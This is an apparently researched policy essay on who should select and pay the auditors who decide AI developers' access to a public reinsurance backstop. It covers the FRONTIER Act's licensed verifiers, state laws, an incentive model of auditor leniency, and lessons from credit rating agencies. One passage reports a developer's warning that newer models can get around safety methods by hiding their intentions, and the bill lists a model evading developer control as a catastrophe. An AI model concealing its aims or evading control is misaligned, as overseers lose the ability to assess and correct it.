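# Who pays and who selects auditors of AI developers for a public reinsurance scheme

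## Why an audit would decide access to public reinsurance, and what can bias it

A public reinsurance scheme, also called a backstop, is a government programme that pays the part of a very large loss above what insurers and the industry have agreed to bear. The United States has had one for nuclear accidents since 1957 and one for terrorism since 2002, and Britain set up a terrorism pool, Pool Re, in 1993. Researchers and insurers have proposed a backstop for artificial intelligence, to cover the rare disaster that would bankrupt the developer and use up its insurer's funds. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have enacted one for AI.

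A government that promises to pay for disasters will want to know whether the companies it covers are careful. An eligibility audit is an outside assessment whose result decides whether a developer, or its insurer, may use public reinsurance. The simplest arrangement is for each developer to hire its own auditor, but this gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Any plan for public reinsurance of AI therefore has to settle who chooses the auditor and who pays.

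### How the layers work

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. This works when each loss is small compared with the pool of premiums and losses rarely happen together, as with house fires. An insurer can protect itself against a very bad year by buying cover from a reinsurer, which might pay the part of any loss above $100 million. But a large enough loss, or one that hits thousands of customers at once, exhausts the reinsurer's funds too, and then either the state pays or the victims go uncompensated.

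An AI disaster could cause large losses and affect many policyholders at once. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could affect thousands of policyholders. They expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and think almost no private cover is available for larger losses. The 37 authors come from insurers, AI laboratories and research institutes. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and could expect business in the lower layers of any public scheme.

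Their model is the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law on nuclear liability. By their figures, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. A hypothetical $20 billion accident would therefore cost insurers $500 million, the industry $13 billion and the government $6.5 billion. The first slice, which the insurer or developer bears before anyone else pays, is called the retention.

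*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recommends that Congress prepare the same structure for AI. It credits the AIUC group with figures for the AI version of about $500 million of private retention, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But in the text by Trout and colleagues, $500 million is the first layer for nuclear power, and the low tens of billions mark the point at which private insurers begin to strain. A note under their diagram of an AI scheme calls its proportions illustrative. The proposal therefore gives an order of payment but not yet a costed design. CSIS treats the order as the part that matters, with public money paying only after industry money and never replacing it.

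The order matters because of moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme of 2002 a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, whereas Price-Anderson has brought the government a modest net income. An industry pool also gives each member a reason to watch the others. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) takes this further and proposes a mutual, an insurer that the frontier developers would own together. It would enforce standards and review incidents with its members' money at stake.

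CSIS proposes that Congress draft the law now but withhold the money until there are data on losses. The draft would have to specify which kind of model failure counts, what total loss triggers the scheme, and which official certifies the event. An example of what could go wrong is the dispute of about $1.4 billion between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war. The two sides settled in January 2024.

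### Why anyone is discussing a backstop

The AI developer Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has warned that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning appears in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public.

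Lawyers write such passages so that shareholders cannot later complain that they weren't warned, and the sentence is not an estimate. The cover that developers can buy is better evidence. CSIS reports that OpenAI's insurance stops at roughly $300 million and that specialist AI policies top out at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which came from a commercial lawsuit and was nowhere near a catastrophe. A developer facing damages many times larger would be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay what a court might award and so would be little deterred by the prospect.

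Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, insurance law scholars whose argument CSIS reports, expect worries about AI's insurability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They observe that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and say a dedicated market should grow as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that a backstop would then never trigger and would cost nothing. But a guarantee can change people's behaviour long before it pays anything, which is the complaint against the terrorism programme.

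Trout (2024) gives a better reply in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. No government can credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without relief, so the state already insures AI developers, free of charge and without conditions. If that is right, a written scheme at least lets the state charge for this insurance and set conditions on it.

China has come closest to acting. In March 2026, four government agencies issued guidelines for a national reserve system to support insurance in AI and other priority technologies, with pilots in three regions. According to CSIS, the stated aim is faster adoption. The guidelines set a policy direction for insurers but fall some way short of a layered scheme for catastrophes.

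### Setting a price or checking the developer

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool, and federal reinsurance for extreme losses. The pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, whereas nuclear operators pay together only after an accident has used up the private insurance. Access would depend on "adaptive eligibility criteria", and Stetler expects the arrangement to produce the incentives and information needed to govern advanced AI. An eligibility audit would be needed to determine whether a developer meets the criteria.

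Trout proposed a programme in which access would not depend on an audit. Every developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join. The state would cover developers directly and charge them a fee for every training run. To set the fees, a government agency would put a value on various disasters, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities.

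Developers would want to report low risks, so the survey uses a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and the rule pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts put a certain risk above one in a hundred when the group had expected only 20% to do so, those who gave that answer earn more. In theory, an expert who believes that most others are honest then does best by being honest too. Trout adds that independent experts should greatly outnumber developers, that collusion should bring heavy fines, and that a developer's own answer could be left out when its fee is calculated. Part of the fees would go to safety research.

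The case against relying on inspection is that it is expensive and that a public agency would struggle to learn what well-funded developers know about their own systems. A survey also lets developers reveal how worried they are without handing over secrets. Trout concedes that the survey's scoring rule needs more testing. The proposal's sample question is how likely a given disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing. Outside experts can have a view on that, but most of them could not know whether a particular company runs the safeguards it advertises, and testing the scoring rule would not fix this.

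Prices encourage care only if they depend on conduct. The government set the fee for each nuclear plant by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number. Trout remarks that such a fee could have influenced the size of plants but not how carefully operators ran them. A companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), gives private insurers a larger part. Lawmakers would make insurance compulsory, insurers would do some of a regulator's work, and the state would keep only the strictly uninsurable risks. By 2026, Trout and colleagues included standards, audits and technical tests in what cover for extreme losses requires, and suggested that a state could impose security requirements in exchange for a backstop.

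CSIS argues for audits because insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the controls they claim, and so cannot price the risk. It proposes licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI developers or systems against safety standards. The nonprofit Fathom developed the IVO idea and sponsored the CSIS paper.

### What a wrong pass costs, and whom

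A wrong pass is a favourable audit result for a developer that did not meet the standard. In a hypothetical scheme with five developers of equal size and layers as large as the nuclear ones, an auditor passes a careless developer whose system then causes $40 billion of damage. The insurer would pay $500 million. The pool would pay $13 billion, or $2.6 billion from each member, so the four developers that did nothing wrong would pay $10.4 billion between them. Taxpayers would pay the remaining $26.5 billion. If the careless developer went bankrupt, someone else would also have to cover its share of the pool. Unless the law provides otherwise, the auditor would pay for none of the damage and would lose only the developer's business.

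The analogy with nuclear power is weaker here because, as Trout and colleagues note, there are inherently few frontier AI companies to insure. With so few members, each would bear a large share of the pool's losses. The pool would provide little protection if one audit that wrongly passes a developer could ruin it.

In May 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, asked the US Treasury to recommend a federal reinsurance programme for cyberattacks, with safeguards that would suit AI equally well. FDD (2026) proposes a minimum total loss before the programme pays, a retention, coinsurance (the insurer keeps a percentage of the loss above its retention), a cap on total liability, and recoupment (the government later recovers money it has paid out). Each of these protects taxpayers by shifting losses to someone else. Coinsurance leaves more of the loss with the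 insurer, recoupment can make the industry repay the government, and victims may get nothing for losses above the cap.

An auditor can also wrongly fail a developer. That developer loses access to the backstop and will complain at once, with evidence. Nobody complains when an auditor wrongly passes a developer, because the developer is content and the taxpayers and fellow members who carry the risk do not know that they carry it.

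### Four choices that people run together

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to plans in which licensed IVOs compete for developers' business, because letting developers pick their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest. Weil would instead require liability insurance, so that the insurers assessing the risk have their own capital at stake. Trout and colleagues, including Weil, similarly object that firms selling AI assurance lack a financial stake proportional to the risk they assess.

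Hiring an auditor involves two separate decisions, who selects the auditor and who pays. A public body can choose the firm and bill the developer, or a levy (a compulsory charge on all developers in a scheme, paid into a common fund) can pay for an auditor that the developer picked. Schemes can also differ in whether anyone checks the auditor's work, for instance by a back-check, in which a second party repeats part of the audit to test whether the first report was accurate. The law determines whether the auditor, an insurer, the pool or the public pays when an audit passes a developer that should have failed. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would let developers hire licensed verifiers, but that alone would not determine whether back-checks take place or who is liable. Where insurers choose the inspectors, they have no financial stake in losses above the level at which the backstop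 begins.

A simple condition shows how the four decisions bear on one another. Consider an auditor who has found that a developer falls short and is tempted to pass it anyway. Leniency pays when

q × V > p × L

Here q is the added chance of losing the client after an honest fail, V is the value of future fees from that client, p is the chance that someone discovers a wrong pass, and L is the penalty the auditor then suffers. With the invented values q = 0.5, V = $30 million, p = 0.05 and L = $100 million, an honest fail costs the auditor $15 million in expected fees. A wrong pass costs $5 million in expected penalties, so an auditor who cares only about money would issue the wrong pass.

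Each of the usual remedies changes one of the four terms. For each term, the table gives the value at which leniency stops being profitable in this example if the other three stay the same.

| Remedy | Term it changes | Leniency stops paying when |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned audit (a public body or independent fund chooses the firm) | lowers q | q is below about 0.17 |
| Mandatory rotation (the auditor must give up the client after a fixed number of years) | lowers V | V is below $10 million |
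| Back-checks | raise p | p is above 0.15 |
| Liability for a wrong pass | raises L | L is above $300 million |

Mandatory rotation makes honesty more profitable than leniency only near the end of an auditor's term. If the $30 million is six annual fees of $5 million and the law ends the engagement after six audits, five fees are still to come at the first audit. An honest fail then puts $12.5 million at risk, while the penalty for leniency is worth $5 million. Leniency remains more profitable through the third audit and breaks even at the fourth, so honesty is the better choice only in the last two years. A shorter term helps sooner, but the auditors know the developer less well.

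The effectiveness of back-checks depends on how reliably inspectors catch wrong passes. If inspectors repeat one audit in ten, chosen at random, and catch every wrong pass, p rises from 0.05 to 0.145 and the expected penalty rises to $14.5 million, just short of what is needed. Repeating one in five raises the expected penalty to $24 million, which is more than enough, but if the inspectors miss half of the wrong passes, it falls back to $14.5 million.

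Liability can't cost an auditor more than it owns, so auditors, like developers, can be judgment-proof. If a court awards $300 million against a firm worth $100 million, L stays near $100 million, whatever the statute provides.

Two measures that are too weak on their own can together make leniency unprofitable for the auditor. If q falls from 0.5 to 0.25, leniency still pays, because the auditor protects $7.5 million and stands to lose $5 million. If p doubles to 0.10 instead, leniency also pays, because the auditor protects $15 million and stands to lose $10 million. If both change, the auditor protects $7.5 million but stands to lose $10 million.

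Payment enters the condition only through q and V, which depend on who can take the money away, so much of the argument about "developer-paid" audits is really about selection. A levy that pays whichever auditor the developer picks leaves q unchanged, since the developer can still pick another firm next year. An assigned auditor who collects a fixed fee from the developer may have little to fear, unless the same firm hopes to sell that developer advice, in which case the prospect of that work counts toward V.

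The condition also omits the professional pride of some auditors and the honest mistakes behind some wrong passes. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that newer models can more easily get around some of the company's safety methods, for example by hiding what they are trying to do, and that it may therefore become worse at measuring how well aligned they are. An unbiased auditor would face the same difficulty, so changing the auditor's incentives would not remove it.

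Of these terms, p is the most likely to be tiny. In many trades a bad inspection shows up soon, as when a roof leaks, but a backstop covers events that hardly ever happen. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a developer with a wrong pass has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. It then has about a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one, and over those years a lenient auditor's record looks the same as a strict one's. If a catastrophe were the only way to discover a wrong pass and each audit covered one year, p would be at most 0.01, and L would have to exceed $1.5 billion for an honest audit to be more profitable. Even a catastrophe may be weak evidence of a wrong pass, since a developer that fully met the standard can have one too. Smaller incidents happen more often, so the incident database that CSIS wants for pricing could also help find wrong passes.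 A run of minor failures at a developer with a clean audit is a reason to repeat the audit.

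## Licensed verifiers hired by the developer: the FRONTIER Act and the state laws of 2026

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. It may therefore become normal for the largest AI companies to choose and pay their own auditors, whatever Congress does.

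The most detailed attempt to put such hiring into law is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill dated July 22 and led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *US HB9925*, a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan, lists it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill's audit provisions don't give developers public insurance, but Weil points out that an amendment could tie verification to insurance. A public backstop would need verifiers, and the bill's hiring rules are the best available guide to what a developer-paid eligibility audit would look like in American law.

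### Which developers need an auditor

The bill applies to companies that train foundation models with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenues and $10 billion in spending. Both need a yearly compliance audit, and very large developers also need a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

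A company counts as very large only if it meets both the spending and the revenue test. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion in three years but sold only $4 billion of services would not need a licensed verifier, although its models might be as dangerous as those of a company that did. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. A public reinsurer could hardly accept this exemption, since companies with low revenue are the least able to pay for a disaster. Trout's compulsory programme avoided the problem by setting its threshold in computing power alone.

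### The yearly compliance audit

Every large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it finds and limits catastrophic risks. Each year it must hire a third party to check that it has followed the framework. The auditor does not need a licence but must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. It has a right of access to the developer's records, staff and systems, though the developer may restrict note-taking and insist that the review take place at the developer's offices.

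The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, describe any material departures, assess its internal controls and list the people who did the work. The lead auditor signs it. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

This audit checks whether a developer keeps the promises in its own framework. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but a developer that promised little beyond them would have an easier audit than one that promised more. If access to a backstop depended on this audit alone, developers could qualify most easily by promising less.

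The bill lets the developer pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. "Financial interest" must mean something like shares or loans, because the bill allows paid contracts, and a paid contract already gives the auditor an interest in its client in the everyday sense.

The bill prohibits paying an auditor a bonus for passing the developer, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. A developer that explicitly offered next year's contract as a reward for a pass might be breaking the rule on conditional payment. But developers rarely need to be explicit, because an auditor who has watched a competitor lose a client after a harsh report will know that the same could happen to them.

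### The licensed verifier

An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

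The bill counts safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a poor test for deciding whether taxpayers should insure the model, because the benefits go to users and shareholders while the reinsurer bears only the losses. It may still be a sensible test for deciding whether the public should have the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model promises $500 billion of benefits and has a 2% chance of causing $40 billion of damage. It easily passes the bill's test, since the expected damage is $800 million. With layers as large as the nuclear ones, taxpayers would pay $26.5 billion of the $40 billion, an expected cost of $530 million. An eligibility audit would need a standard that excludes the benefits.

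The IVO decides how often to report, but it must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations. The IVO has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary of the findings along with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

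Simultaneous delivery is useful because a developer that dislikes a report can't keep it from the government by dismissing the verifier. The rule does less to prevent pressure before delivery, since section 5, which governs verification, doesn't stop an IVO from discussing a draft with its client.

The IVO's lead assessor signs each report and certifies that it is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and has no conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the regulations. If the IVO concludes that new information undermines a favourable finding, it must file a supplemental report within seven days. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development or use.

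The Under Secretary may also order an extra assessment at any time, including to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". This power allows back-checks but does not require them. The Under Secretary can order the developer to obtain the assessment, which would let the developer choose the second checker too. The Under Secretary can instead order a licensed IVO to submit a report, but this is a true back-check only if that IVO did not do the original assessment. Even then, the second IVO may hope to win the same developer's business.

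### Who pays the verifier

Sections 3 to 7, which cover licensing, verification and the verifier market, don't specify who pays the IVO. The developer must "retain" one, and a client normally pays the firm it retains. Weil reads the bill as letting developers select and pay. The bans on result-dependent fees and mutual financial interests apply to the yearly compliance audit, and section 5 doesn't repeat either for IVOs.

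The Under Secretary would instead write conflict-of-interest rules within 180 days of enactment. The rules would have to require IVOs to report their funding sources and revenue and to examine their own staff and leadership for ties to the industry. Each applicant would have to demonstrate its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" to get a licence.

If that phrase covers income, an IVO that depends on developers' fees could not qualify, and IVOs would need another source of money, such as a levy. If it covers only shareholdings and personal connections, every IVO could take all of its revenue from the companies it assesses. One option between the two is to cap the share of an IVO's revenue that may come from one client.

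### Getting and losing a licence

An applicant submits a plan that describes its tests and methods, how it will keep them current, how it will prescribe and follow up on corrections, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary must find every element adequate. Panels of experts would advise on granting and revoking licences.

The bill requires revocation if the Under Secretary makes any of six findings:

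- the plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from its plan badly enough to impair its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the industry;
- models that it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has not met its obligations under section 5.

When a model falls short, the IVO keeps its licence if it can show that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer's failure to make them was to blame. This defence gives IVOs a reason to report problems candidly. It could also encourage them to write long lists of recommendations, more to protect themselves than to guide the developer. The IVO must later sign an opinion on whether the developer's response is good enough, which limits that tactic.

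Section 5 sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that break its rules. It forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so. It gives licensed IVOs near-complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. An IVO's main risk would therefore be losing its licence.

### What changed by December

Trahan has since revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally on it, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

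Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, explained that the July text would take precedence over new state laws on third-party auditing of frontier models. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in force. A state could therefore require something stricter than a verifier chosen by the developer, and a developer might have to meet both the state and federal requirements.

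Hashim and colleagues compare the FRONTIER Act with two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses IVOs but requires approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. If an IVO's report counted toward approval under the MONITOR Act, an unfavorable report could delay a product worth billions, and the developer would have a much stronger reason than under the FRONTIER Act to look for a lenient verifier.

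### The states

California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, although Weil had written in July that the bill had failed. As Weil described the bill before the signing, a private organization accredited by the state attorney general would set standards, and developers that met them would be shielded from tort liability (liability for harm done to others). The governor signed AB 1405 the same day, which in its 2025 form would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency.

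Connecticut's law, enacted in the spring, creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company in court but would not protect it completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. Ohio's HB 628 would also attach a legal presumption about liability to verification.

Illinois and New York are less useful for comparing ways to hire a verifier. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as a transparency and accountability measure for the largest models. Published accounts of New York's RAISE Act differ on whether it requires an outside audit.

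| Scheme | Who chooses the firm | Who pays | What the government controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledge | Developer | Developer | Nothing binding |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), yearly audit | Developer | Developer, with no fee tied to the result | Minimum content of the framework |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), IVO | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Sections 3 to 7 name no payer; Weil expects the developer | Licences, conflict rules, extra assessments |
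| California, SB 813 (as Weil described it in July) | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | Accreditation by the attorney general |
| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer, from at most five IVOs | Typically the developer | Approval by the consumer-protection department |

In the last three rows, the government decides which firms may do the work, and each developer picks one of them. None of the five rows describes an assigned audit.

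### Weil's objection

Weil starts from the fact, shown in the table's middle columns, that developers typically select and pay their verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would narrow the list of eligible firms, but the developer would still choose which one to hire.

He then argues that verifiers need repeat business. The bill makes this need unusually strong, because very few companies earn and spend enough to count as very large. An IVO that loses one client may lose a third of its income and have no other client to turn to, whereas an accountant can look for a replacement among thousands of companies.

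From these premises Weil concludes that competition among IVOs rewards leniency. Developers will choose a lenient verifier, which gives the others a reason to loosen their standards too. He compares IVOs with the credit-rating agencies that issuers of securities shopped among before the 2008 financial crisis.

This conclusion also assumes that developers can tell in advance which verifier is lenient. The licensing system may help them do so. Each IVO proposes its own methods, and Fathom considers it a strength that the bill doesn't write a single testing method into law. A lenient verifier can then look like one with a different approach, whereas it would stand out if every verifier ran the same tests. The published summaries would still show developers which approach produces mild reports.

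Manufacturers have long paid the certifier UL to test their products, and people still trust UL's mark. Weil replies that buyers are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. Someone choosing an electric heater doesn't want it to catch fire, so the maker gains from a test that buyers trust. But much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer, so customers have less reason to demand a strict verifier.

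He also thinks a reward for passing makes matters worse. If passing brings a liability shield, the developer does what earns the shield instead of looking for every worthwhile way to reduce risk. Access to public reinsurance would be the same kind of reward, and possibly a larger one.

### Can licensing keep verifiers honest?

Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that government licensing and bans on verifiers holding equity in developers prevent conflicts of interest at IVOs. Fathom, which has the most to gain from this argument, funded his paper, but that does not make the argument wrong.

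The equity ban answers Weil's concern less well than licensing does. The ban stops a verifier from profiting when the developer's shares rise, but Weil is worried about the verifier's interest in having its contract renewed. A verifier that owns no shares in any developer can still be afraid of losing its biggest client. With licensing, it also has to fear losing its licence.

Weil replies that licensing brings back the problem IVOs were meant to solve. The case for private verifiers begins with the government's lack of expertise. In answers to questions about the June draft that preceded the bill, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) called private IVOs "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". But officials must still recognise when a verifier is too easy on its clients, which requires second-guessing technical judgments and resisting pressure from powerful companies.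 Weil questions why a government that could reliably do this would need to outsource verification.

He has found a real difficulty, but the reply overstates it. The state would need people as expert as the verifiers, but far fewer of them, because they would check only a sample of the work. Six very large developers with two reports a year each would produce 12 reports, and repeating one in five would mean two or three back-checks a year. A small office of good engineers might manage that, even if it couldn't assess every developer continuously.

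The bill does little to fund even that small office. It lets the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers for a public register, but only enough to cover the cost of running it, so the fees couldn't pay for back-checks. The bill's standard would also make the results of back-checks hard to use, because two competent assessors can disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. A second report that reaches a different answer won't necessarily show that the first was lenient. A narrower standard, such as whether a particular safeguard was running on a particular date, would be much easier to enforce.

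Fathom emphasises results, and praises the government's power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". This could work well for ordinary failures, but there may be no evidence from the field for decades about the catastrophes that a backstop would cover. Other sources of evidence are also limited. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but an employee who knows that an IVO softened its findings may have no incident to report.

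### The incentive condition under the bill

The earlier condition, q × V > p × L, set the fees that an honest fail puts at risk against the expected penalty for a wrong pass. Under the FRONTIER Act the penalty, L, is mainly the loss of the licence, and with it the fees from every client. For an IVO with n equally valuable clients, L is therefore about n × V. The fees cancel out, and leniency pays when

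q > n × p

With the earlier invented values of q = 0.5 and p = 0.05, an IVO would need more than ten clients for honesty to be the better choice. There may not be ten very large developers in the world. The table shows how likely discovery would have to be to make honesty the better choice for verifiers with fewer clients.

| Clients of the IVO | Honesty pays when p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
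| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.08 |

Back-checks that repeat one report in five would raise p to 0.24, as in the earlier example, if they caught every wrong pass. An IVO with three clients would then do better by being honest, but one with two clients would still gain slightly from leniency. If the back-checks missed half of the wrong passes, the IVO with three clients would also gain from leniency.

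The threat of revocation is thus weakest against a small verifier with one important client, which is also the kind of firm that a developer seeking leniency would look for. A rule that no client may provide more than a quarter of an IVO's revenue would remove such firms from the market, since every IVO would need at least four clients. But if there are six developers and each hires one IVO, only one IVO could meet the rule. Developers would then have no choice of verifier, so q would fall to almost zero. The government could hardly revoke the only licence, because that would leave every very large developer unverified. The bill makes revocation compulsory once the Under Secretary has made one of the six findings, but an official who fears the consequences can delay making it.

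The reporting rules probably reduce q, because the government would see a critical report followed by a change of verifier, and a sensible Under Secretary would treat that as a reason for an extra assessment. Section 5 does not require government consent before a developer dismisses its IVO, a rule that would reduce q further.

Public reinsurance, by contrast, would raise q. Under the July text, a developer that receives a critical report must respond to it and may suffer some embarrassment. If the developer could also lose access to a backstop worth billions because of the report, it would have far more reason to replace the verifier. With q at 0.8 instead of 0.5, even an IVO with three clients and perfect back-checks on one report in five would gain from leniency, so licensing rules strong enough for the FRONTIER Act might be too weak for a backstop.

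## Credit rating agencies: what happened when the rated party chose and paid

The bond market has long used an arrangement much like the one in the FRONTIER Act. The US government recognises a small group of credit rating agencies, and companies that want to borrow choose among them and pay for the rating. Weil cites these agencies as a warning. Economists have tried to measure how much the arrangement distorts ratings, and their findings differ somewhat.

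### What a rating is worth

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay and how much investors would recover if it did not. Standard & Poor's (S&P) rates bonds from AAA down to D, which means the bond is already in default. Bonds rated BBB− or higher count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk".

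John Moody offered the first ratings for sale in a printed volume in 1909. No rule required anyone to use them, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) finds that they changed bond yields, so investors evidently learned something from them.

Regulators later gave ratings legal force. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set new capital requirements for brokers, who had to value bonds below investment grade at a larger discount. The ratings had to come from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". No law or regulation defined the term, and SEC staff granted the status by letter to agencies that asked for it (Congressional Research Service, 2005). Other rules tie the capital requirements of banks and insurers to the ratings of the bonds they own, and many pension and money market funds can hold only investment-grade bonds. A company downgraded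 one step from BBB−, the lowest investment grade, to BB+ therefore loses access to some lenders. An eligibility audit would similarly separate AI developers that qualify for public reinsurance from those that don't.

Investors originally paid for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers (the companies selling the bonds) in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites one explanation from the economist Lawrence White. Cheap photocopiers let subscribers copy ratings books for their friends, so the issuer was the only party an agency could reliably charge. In 2008 S&P charged up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed for most corporate bonds, with a minimum of $67,500, so rating a $500 million bond could cost the issuer $212,500. Safety audits have the same difficulty, because everyone who shares the risk can use a published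 result without paying for it.

### How shopping biases honest ratings

An issuer that chooses its agency can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose, in an invented example, that a bond deserves an A and three agencies assess it independently. Each is equally likely to rate it one step too high, correctly, or one step too low. If the issuer had to publish one rating picked at random, the errors would cancel out over many bonds. If the issuer sees all three ratings and publishes only the highest, the published rating is too high in 19 cases out of 27, or about 70%. It is too low in only one case, when all three agencies rate the bond too low. On average, the published rating is two-thirds of a step too high.

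This is ratings shopping, and it gets worse as more agencies compete. In the example, the average error is 0.44 of a step with two agencies and 0.86 with five.

The incentive condition, q × V > p × L, covers deliberate leniency. When a client shops among auditors, it picks one who has made an honest mistake in its favor, so heavier penalties for leniency would do little. Publishing every assessment a client commissions would help more, as would having someone other than the client choose the assessor before anyone knows the result.

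Ratings shopping works only if the issuer can keep worse ratings from appearing. It usually can't do this with ordinary corporate bonds. According to Becker and Milbourn, S&P and Moody's rate essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, because the companies' published accounts give them enough information. Issuers have more control over ratings of structured products, which are bundles of loans, such as mortgages, divided into slices called tranches, some of which take losses before others. An agency needs the issuer's own data to rate these products, so the issuer can prevent a rating by withholding the data.

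AI developers are closer to the issuers of structured products. Outsiders can test a released model, but they need the company's cooperation to assess its internal safeguards. The reporting rules in the July text of the FRONTIER Act partly deal with this, but a developer could still sound out several verifiers before hiring one.

The rule for combining assessments also matters. Until July 2005, the Lehman Brothers bond index classified a bond by the lower of its S&P and Moody's ratings, so a company with one BBB− and one BB+ was classified as junk. The index then added ratings from Fitch, a smaller agency, and used the middle of the three, so the same company could move into the investment-grade index by obtaining a BBB− from Fitch. A backstop would also need a rule for conflicting audits, because if one pass is enough, a developer that fails can keep hiring auditors until one passes it.

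### Did ratings rise when issuers began to pay?

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which created a good natural experiment because both agencies were rating the same bonds under different payment systems. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bond. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

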